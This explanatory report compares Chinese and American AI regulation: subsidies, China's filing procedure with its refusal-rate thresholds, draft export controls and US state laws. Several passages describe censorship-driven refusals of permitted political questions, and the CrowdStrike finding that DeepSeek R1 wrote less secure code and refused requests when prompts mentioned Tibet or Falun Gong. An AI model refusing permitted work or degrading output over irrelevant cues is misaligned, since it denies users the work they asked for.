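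A rough calculation suggests that subsidised computing could explain only a small part of the price gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic. At July 2026 prices, output from Anthropic's Fable cost about 57 times as much as output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which cost $0.87 per million tokens. If a voucher paid 60% of all DeepSeek's computing costs and the company passed on the entire saving, its price would fall to 40% of what it would otherwise be. Without the voucher, DeepSeek would charge about $2.18, and Anthropic's price would still be about 23 times as high. The comparison is only approximate because the two models differ in capability and the companies in their profit margins.

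The chairmen have a stronger case that state money helps developers survive. A developer that loses money needs investors who will keep funding it, and now that most foreign capital has left, many of those investors are Chinese state funds. Without them, some of DeepSeek's smaller rivals would probably have closed earlier or charged more. By staying in business, these rivals put pressure on every other developer, Chinese or American, to keep prices low.

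### The precedent of solar panels and electric cars

Defenders of the Chinese approach reply that it works by being wasteful. China backed far too many makers of solar panels and electric cars, most of them failed, and the survivors lead the world. According to Wang, about 500 electric-car ventures started between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences, and about 400 closed after the government began to withdraw support in 2020. Price wars left the survivors with very low costs. In 2025 BYD sold roughly 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

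DiPippo and colleagues similarly argue that much of what Beijing now calls waste may be better understood as "the cost side of a model" that also produced speed, scale and low prices. On this view, an investor's count of failed companies is the wrong measure, because the state wanted an industry and did not need most of the companies in it to survive.

Market leadership does not prove that the spending was worthwhile. The OECD found in 2026 that subsidies explained about 60% of the global market share that expanding Chinese companies had gained, without significant improvements in productivity or profits. Subsidies also continued after the industry succeeded. Boullenois and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers of electric cars and batteries received $17.5 billion in 2024. Chinese taxpayers and savers helped fund the low prices that foreign customers paid.

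AI has followed part of the same course. By mid-2023 Chinese companies had produced at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Baidu's Robin Li called this a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. A price war then cut developers' prices by more than 90%, according to Wang, and Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face in March 2026.

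Downloads have not brought in much money. Only four Chinese companies appeared in a ranking, cited by Boullenois and colleagues, of the world's 100 largest AI applications by annual recurring revenue. Together they took in $447 million, or 1.2% of the total. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when a company in Europe or America installs it, whereas a carmaker earns something on each car it exports. If exports are to support Chinese AI as they did Chinese cars, developers will have to sell more services or build the models into phones, robots and vehicles.

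China could also make nearly everything that an electric car or a solar panel needed, so more money led to more factories and lower costs, but it cannot yet make enough advanced chips for AI. Nexithon Technologies reported that DeepSeek, which had just raised 100 billion yuan, began limiting long conversations and some document reading on 15 November 2026 because it was short of computing capacity. Even with more money from investors, the company would still have to wait for chips. Of all the state's AI spending, the money for chip factories and memory is the most likely to relieve that shortage, though it will take years.

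## What must a Chinese developer do before it releases a model?

A Chinese company that wants to open a chatbot to the public must test its training data and the chatbot's answers against a national standard, send the results to a provincial regulator, and wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to approve the service. This procedure is called model filing. It applies to public services, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. Since 16 October 2026, developers have also had to register before they transfer certain AI technologies abroad.

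### Which uses need approval

A Chinese developer needs no approval for a chatbot that only its own staff use. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Regulators added this exemption when they softened their first draft.

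Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. The phrase comes from a 2018 rule on forums, blogs and chat groups, which officials worried people could use to spread news or organise crowds. In practice, the requirement covers almost any chatbot the public can use.

| Use of the model | What the developer needs |
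|---|---|
| Internal research, or a tool for the company's own staff | No filing |
| Public chatbot on a model the company trained or fine-tuned | Algorithm filing and model filing |
| Public app that calls another company's approved model | Registration with the provincial regulator, a shorter procedure |
| Service only for users abroad | No model filing, but export rules may apply |

Business software is harder to classify. If the start-up sells Lantern to a bank for internal use, the exemption probably applies. If the bank puts Lantern in its customer app, someone has to file or register that app. The measures do not mention publishing model weights, which is one reason Chinese companies have been able to release open-weight models without waiting for a chatbot to pass review.

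### Algorithm filing

The start-up's first submission, called an algorithm filing, describes how its system works. China introduced these filings in March 2022 for recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video on Douyin, and extended them in January 2023 to software that generates text, images, audio or video. The start-up enters its details in an online system, states the algorithm's type and purpose, and attaches its own risk assessment. It also writes a short description for the public.

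The 2022 rules give a company ten working days after launch to file and give regulators 30 working days to process a complete application, so algorithm filing is fairly predictable. However, filing is mainly a disclosure procedure and does not allow the start-up to launch Lantern, which requires showing how the model behaves.

### The 31 risks

The tests come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee published at the end of February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept its list of risks and its main thresholds. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so no law directly requires a company to follow it. But companies have little choice, because regulators use the standard to judge their applications.

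The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. The company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
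| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets | 20 |
| Harm to other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in a medical or counselling service | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company has to write at least 870 more on subjects of its choice. It must also compile at least 10,000 blocked keywords for the first two categories.

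Safety teams in any country would recognize much of this list, but the first category makes political conformity part of a product's safety test. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a July 2026 report by two research groups, which found that Chinese technical standards increasingly treat departures from Party-approved accounts as a security risk. Making Lantern accurate and polite is therefore not enough to pass. The company has to know which answers about Chinese politics officials consider wrong, which the standard does not specify.

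### The tests, with numbers

Before collecting any data, the company takes a sample from each source, such as a website or a collection of books, and checks it for "illegal and unhealthy" information. The term comes from content rules that list 20 kinds of material, from inciting subversion to sensational headlines and celebrity scandals. If more than 5% of the sample is material of these kinds, the company must not collect data from that source. The company then tests the assembled data and the finished model.

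| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
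| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Suppose the start-up's reviewers read 4,000 items of training data and reject 132. The data passes because 96.7% of the items are acceptable, and it would pass with up to 160 rejections. If the full collection has 2 billion documents, software must check at least 200 million of them and may flag no more than 4 million. Lantern also passes the answer test, with 917 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions.

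The refusal tests are harder because changes that help a model pass one can make it fail the other. The second bank contains harmless questions on delicate subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and the model has to answer them. Say Lantern refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions, or 96%, but fails because it also refuses 21 of the 300 permitted ones, or 7%. The engineers loosen the filter, and refusals of permitted questions fall to 12, or 4%. But Lantern now refuses only 282 forbidden questions, or 94%, and fails the other test. A longer list of blocked words cannot solve this, since a question about a historical event may be allowed in one wording and forbidden in another, so the engineers have to train the model to tell them apart.

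With samples of only 300 questions, the result also depends partly on chance. A model that would refuse 94% of all forbidden questions falls short of the standard but would still pass more than one time in four. One that would refuse 97% would pass about 98% of the time. A sensible developer therefore aims well above the threshold, which means blocking more questions and increases the risk of failing the test on permitted ones.

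The bigger weakness is that the company writes the questions and grades the answers itself, or pays an assessor to do so. A good score could simply mean that the questions were easy. To address this, regulators retest the model with their own questions.

### From the provincial office to Beijing

The start-up now applies for model filing.

1. It sends the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office an application form, its security assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
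2. Provincial officials check the documents and question the chatbot through test accounts. They can ask for corrections and new tests.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing, which carries out its own review.
4. If Beijing approves, Lantern receives a filing number. The company has to display the number and the model's name in the app or on its product page.

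In July 2024, the Financial Times reported an anonymous employee's account of the review at an AI company in Hangzhou. The employee said that officials ran the audit at the company's office and that the company failed the first time without a clear explanation. It then asked competitors what might be wrong and spent months adjusting the model. This account may not be typical, but it suggests that companies must meet more than the published thresholds and that a newcomer without contacts at other firms is at a disadvantage.

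The interim measures set no deadline for approval, and the Cyberspace Administration does not publish processing times. Chinese lawyers and filing agents commonly quote three to six months for a full filing and less for an app that calls an approved model. Baidu announced Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. That interval is an imperfect guide to processing times because regulators were still writing the measures for most of it. They approved Ernie Bot about two weeks after the measures took effect.

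Approvals have become much more common. The Cyberspace Administration reports that 64 services had completed model filing by the end of 2023, 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Another 105 apps had completed the shorter registration by the end of 2024. These totals show that regulators have not kept the market for a few favoured companies, but they are not enough to judge how hard the test is, because the administration does not report how many applicants failed or gave up.

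### Labels and duties after launch

Under measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, Lantern must label what it produces. It adds a visible or audible label, such as a line of text beside an answer or a spoken notice in an audio clip. On an image, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. Lantern also adds a hidden label to each file's metadata, with the company's name or code and a reference number.

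Social media platforms must check uploaded files for these hidden labels. A platform marks a post as AI-generated if it finds a label, or as suspected if it finds no label but detects signs of AI. Users can ask Lantern's developer for a version without the visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the developer must keep a record for at least six months. Nobody may remove labels to deceive others, although a user can strip metadata from a file in seconds.

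Other duties continue for as long as the service runs. If Lantern produces illegal content, the company must stop and remove it, correct the model and report the incident. It has to handle complaints, protect what users type and restrict users who break the law with the chatbot. Under TC260-003, the setting that keeps conversations out of training data must be no more than four clicks away. The company also repeats its security assessment after a major update.

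Enforcement relies partly on app stores. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store just before the interim measures took effect. The Cyberspace Administration also runs enforcement campaigns. In June 2025 it said the first stage of one had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs and agents. That campaign targeted services offered without filing, among other violations.

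### Companions, agents and a general AI law

China regulates AI through separate measures like these. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article provides for support for AI research, training data and computing power, as well as ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but it sets no new test for Lantern.

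The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on 27 December 2025 for chatbots that imitate a friend, partner or relative, and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and providers could not simulate an elderly user's relatives. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

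These rules address dependence and self-harm, which the 31 risks in the general standard barely cover. They would affect Lantern only if the start-up gave it a personality and marketed it as a companion. Developers must already file agents that carry out tasks for users if the public can use them. But the government's most detailed thresholds for agents are in a proposal about exports.

### The talks that preceded the export rules

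In June 2026 China's commerce ministry began asking leading developers whether it should limit foreign access to their best models. Quartz (2026), summarising a Reuters report of 7 July based on three people with knowledge of the talks, named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu as participants. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. They also covered the idea of treating the theft or unauthorised disclosure of proprietary AI as a violation of national security.

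Later in July, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that the ministry had discussed stopping foreign users from downloading model weights and limiting transfers of training data, while letting customers abroad use the models as a service. The ministry also wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's leading start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* added that people in the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls.

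The ministry did not propose a ban on downloads in October. A ban would have ended the open releases through which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot won most of their foreign developers. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that companies had raised many concerns about early drafts and that the published version reflected them well. Its sources were two lawyers who had taken part in the discussions. The account has an interest in making the process look consultative, but the difference between the July reports and the October text supports its version.

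### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited or restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries want to ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) provides the catalogue in English.

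A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, according to the draft's annex as set out in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026):

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Suppose Lantern's model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the first threshold. If the model has 300 billion parameters in total, it is also far below the second. But it would still need a licence if it came ninth in a leading international ranking.

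The parameter test would affect several leading developers. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) cites press reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, at 1.6 trillion, is below the threshold. The ranking test is less predictable. Kimi K3 was only 22nd on the Arena site in mid-November, but a model can do much better on one evaluation than on another, and its rank may change after a company signs a contract but before it delivers the weights.

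The draft would restrict exports based on a model's training data as well as its size. It would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security and the economy. Models trained on "important data", a broader category, would need a licence whatever their size. A hospital model with a few billion parameters could therefore face stricter rules than Lantern.

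The annex also covers advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 steps in a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools. Exporters would need a licence for these and could not export agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Other restricted items include designs for AI chips made at 14 nanometres or below and technology for linking more than 10,000 chips. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code and require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws.

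### What stays open to foreign users

The draft controls technology transfers but not most sales of services. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that met one of the three tests, based on the commerce ministry spokesperson's answers on the day of the announcement.

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection for other companies' software), an app, a website or an online software service | No export licence |
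| As a lightweight version on their own devices | No export licence |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |
| As a new open-source release | Licence, normally automatic |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On a customer's servers abroad | Licence |

The exemption for open-source technology covers only what a developer has already published, so it is narrower than Stan describes. A company that wants to release new weights would still have to apply for a license, although the spokesperson promised almost immediate approval. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists other cases that could qualify for easier licensing, such as joint research abroad and having chips made in foreign factories.

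The ministry says the draft is meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. That explains the ban on malicious code better than it explains the rest of the draft. Automatic approval for publishing Kimi K3's weights would make little sense if the model were dangerous in foreign hands. The thresholds fit better with the aim of keeping valuable technology in Chinese ownership. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that they would also let the ministry track what leaves the country.

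Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off open models, but was not doing so. An automatic licence supports her reading. It places little burden on a developer while officials want open releases, but once a company needs a licence to publish weights, officials can stop a release by withholding one. Until October 2026, they would have had to use informal pressure.

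### Registration since 16 October

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is in force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, and they have to judge for themselves whether theirs is on the list. The duty covers three kinds of transfer, along with any others that the ministry names:

- selling ownership of the technology to a foreign buyer
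- licensing it for use abroad
- letting a foreign party become the owner or controller of the technology.

The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. It also reports exports that were already under way on 16 October. The ministry would now learn of a foreign takeover of a Chinese start-up with listed technology before the deal closed, whereas Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus only after that deal had closed.

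Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, wrote on 22 October that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration procedure and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, according to Token Runner. DeepSeek had not responded to Reuters when *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported the news, so Yuyuan Tantian is the only source for its registration.

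Registration only informs the ministry and is not a licence, so the headline's "clear" overstates what happened. Both companies finished the procedure within six days of the announcement, but they are prominent firms whose success abroad suits the government. A smaller company with an unfamiliar product may wait longer.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue, so the licence requirement is still a proposal. For now, the start-up would not have to register to let foreign customers use Lantern online, but it would have to register before publishing the weights if its model met one of the three tests.

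## Is regulatory friction lower in China than in the United States?

A Chinese company commonly waits three to six months for permission to open a chatbot to the public, while no American law requires such permission. American executives nevertheless often describe China as having fewer rules. Their argument is stronger for data centres and copyright than for model releases, and some of these executives would profit from the policies they recommend.

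### Who says that China has fewer rules?

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang made the best-known claim that regulatory friction is lower in China in November 2025, when he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he said that American states were considering rules that could result in "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that ran Chinese chips. Huang was comparing rules that states might adopt with a subsidy that Chinese companies already received. In his reported remarks, he did not mention the approval that a Chinese chatbot needs.

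Within hours of saying that China would win the AI race, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang softened the claim, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America". A week earlier, he had said that the United States was well ahead. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China ‘Will Win’ the Global AI Race* objected that the United States had no federal AI regulation and that President Trump's AI plan was already about deregulation.

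Nvidia had two interests in the matter. It sells chips for American data centres, so it gains when the centres are easier to build. It also wanted to sell its better chips in China, a market Huang valued at $50 billion, and he argued that American companies had to be there to win over developers.

Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that Huang made a more specific comparison later that month. He said it takes about three years to go from breaking ground to running an AI supercomputer in the United States, and said of the Chinese, "They can build a hospital in a weekend." The hospital that Wuhan built at the start of the Covid pandemic took about ten days, but his point about construction speed is serious.

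AI developers have objected mainly to state laws. If each state defines a dangerous model differently and sets its own deadlines, a company has to check every product against every law, which is harder for a start-up with one lawyer than for Google. OpenAI made this argument when it asked for relief from 781 state bills. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a single national standard. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to finance it, and both own or invest in companies that the state laws would bind.

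Inconsistent laws across fifty states would burden AI developers even if there were no Chinese developers. The comparison with China adds urgency to the argument against such laws, but it holds only if Chinese developers face less regulatory friction overall.

### Seven kinds of friction

| Kind of friction | China | United States | Heavier in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Review of nearly all public chatbots, commonly three to six months | No legal requirement; federal officials held up two leading developers for under three weeks each in 2026 | China |
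| Political content | Models must stay within official limits | No comparable test for public services | China |
| Catastrophic-risk duties | Mainly voluntary commitments | Published safety frameworks and incident reports in some states; audits in Illinois from 2028 | United States |
| Personal data in training | National privacy law, with exceptions for public information | No general federal privacy law; state laws differ | China, on paper |
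| Copyright in training data | Few cases and small awards | Many lawsuits, one settled for $1.5 billion | United States |
| Data-centre permits and grid access | Energy limits, but local officials usually want the investment | Local opposition and long waits for power | United States |
| Sudden official intervention | Frequent, and hard to challenge in court | More common since early 2026, but companies can sue and win | China |

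The rows cannot be added up into a score because they affect firms differently. The first row does not apply to a firm that trains models for its own use, and the sixth affects a firm that rents all its computing only through its supplier's prices.

### Approval before launch

Until 2026 the contrast with China was simple, because an American developer could release a model whenever it chose. On 2 June that year President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order created a voluntary 30-day window for the government to test models before release and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), took the order as a sign that the administration had little desire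 to regulate the industry.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic responded by turning the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of joint work on the model's "alignment" with American interests.

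OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from the two cases that the system is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a frequent critic of the president, but OpenAI's announcement supports the Center's account of GPT-5.6.

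China's procedure is clearly more burdensome than the American review, both in how long it takes and in how many models it covers. The American review delayed Fable by 18 days and GPT-5.6 by 12, while Baidu waited five and a half months to open Ernie Bot to everyone. The American review applies only to a handful of the most capable models, whereas the Chinese one also covers small companies' chatbots.

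American developers have less information than Chinese developers about what officials want. China publishes the number of test questions and the pass marks, even if its officials also apply unwritten standards. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House finished a framework for its reviews on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It had not done so by 13 October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. Developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, so this part of the American system may become more burdensome as more companies reach the frontier.

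### What political censorship costs a model

China's political rules have no real American counterpart. The Trump administration's order against "woke AI" concerns what federal agencies buy, so a company that does not want their business can ignore it.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the effect of the Chinese rules in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 political questions, repeating each question 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the OpenAI and Meta models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers when they replied. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the developers targeted particular subjects rather than just building more cautious models.

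Some of the distortion begins in the training data. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) trained two simple language models, one on Baidu's encyclopedia and the other on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which censors do not control. The Baidu model associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms than the Wikipedia model did. When they used the models to classify news headlines as positive or negative, the results differed in the same direction. A developer could inherit this bias without filtering anything itself.

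It is harder to tell whether censorship makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. Some evidence comes from the American search company Perplexity, which in February 2025 retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that the model had avoided. Perplexity reported that the new version answered them and performed about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. If censorship had greatly reduced R1's ability, removing it should have raised those scores.

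Perplexity was testing its own product, and retraining a finished model cannot restore knowledge that DeepSeek left out at the start. A better experiment would train two large models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, but no one appears to have done this at frontier scale. Still, Perplexity's result is consistent with Chinese models' generally strong performance on mathematics and code.

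In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported on tests in which it asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about the customer. Without those details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 also refused nearly half of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, although its reasoning often contained a full plan for the program.

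CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws, and it tested one model, which DeepSeek has since replaced. It did not suggest that DeepSeek introduced the flaws deliberately. A plausible explanation is that training R1 to respond negatively to certain words also changed its behaviour on tasks where those words were irrelevant. The affected prompts produced substantially worse code, but most programmers never mention subjects such as Tibet in their prompts.

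Censorship therefore probably hurts developers mainly in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Engineers spend months working on refusals instead of improving the product, and foreign schools and newspapers have reason to avoid a model that misstates history. A company that wants cheap code has much less reason to care, as Airbnb's use of Qwen for customer support suggests.

### American state laws on catastrophic risk

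The United States has more binding rules than China on the dangers that worry many AI researchers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The leading example is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

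Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't need permission to release anything. The maximum fine for each violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties start.

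New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

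These laws overlap heavily, which makes them a fair test of the complaint about a patchwork. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both California's and New York's deadlines. Lawyers still have to compare the definitions, and the Illinois audit will cost money and staff time. But most of the safety work applies in all three states, and leading developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before any of the laws existed.

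How heavy the duties become will depend on enforcement. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. An official would impose almost no friction by accepting a ten-page framework, but could impose a good deal by demanding evidence for each claim in it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed similar voluntary safety commitments, which were drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance and cover testing and dangerous uses. The 31 risks that Chinese regulators test for do not specifically include help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so a developer can pass the state's review without showing that it has checked for either. On this point, Huang is right that China is less regulated.

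### Can Washington override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

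The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2026 with a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly displace a law like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed each of these steps, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. No court has decisively tested that view. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, but before any court ruled, the legislature passed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers, and the governor signed it in May 2026.

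Congress has moved towards a narrower override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would suspend state laws for three years. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the bill. The Democrats take over the House in January, so her version has the better prospects there.

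If Trahan's version passes, California's and Illinois's laws might remain in force, and companies would also have to follow a federal law. The uncertainty adds friction because a developer has to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws that start in January while the federal government argues that states should not have such laws.

### Privacy and copyright in training data

On paper, privacy law is stricter in China than in the United States. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies to have consent or another legal basis for using personal data, and regulators can fine them up to 5% of annual turnover for serious violations. But the law allows reasonable use of information that people have already made public, which covers much of what developers collect from the web. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so developers there face various state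 laws, many of which also exempt public information.

Copyright is a greater risk for AI developers in the United States. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' copying of books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but one added that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court ruled that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's legal summaries when it trained a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains unsettled, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

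Copyright claims have already been expensive for US AI developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books, and the settlement won final court approval in July 2026. The settlement is about a fifth of what DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. Lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending.

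Chinese courts have not imposed comparable costs on developers. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The ruling concerned the service's output and did not settle whether developers may train on protected work. The interim measures require developers to respect intellectual property, and Chinese copyright law has no clear exception for AI training, so Chinese developers also face legal uncertainty.

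This difference supports the American companies' complaint but not their preferred remedy of blocking state AI laws, which would leave federal copyright law unchanged. Congress or the Supreme Court would have to settle the copyright question.

### Permits and power for data centres

Huang's claim is best supported where AI needs land and electricity. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

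The votes were part of a longer trend. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, calculated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Opposition blocked only $18 billion of that and delayed the rest, and delayed projects may still go ahead or move to another county.

A data centre can wait longer for electricity than for a building permit. In 2024 the utility that serves Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that new large sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency said in November 2026 that planned projects there and in Texas far exceeded what the grids could support.

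China regulates data centres too. The planning commission reviews the energy use of large projects, and in its 2024 plan the government told new ones in the national computing hubs to use no more than 0.2 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for each unit that reached the computers. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and local officials earn credit for attracting construction. Residents have few ways to stop a project that those officials support, and they cannot put it to a vote.

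An American company can also build fast when it has a site and is willing to generate its own power. In 2024 xAI got its first Memphis supercomputer running in 122 days. It used an empty factory and gas turbines, and the turbines led to a dispute over air pollution permits. Huang's three years may be typical of a new site, but the most determined American companies have built much faster.

Fast construction also helps China less while chips are scarce. Many of the data centres it built in 2023 and 2024 stood largely idle, and another one would not help a developer waiting a year for processors. Permits and power matter more in the United States because American companies can buy the chips to fill their data centres. If China's chip production catches up while American grids still lag, regulatory friction could become one of the most important factors in the comparison.

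### Sudden intervention by officials

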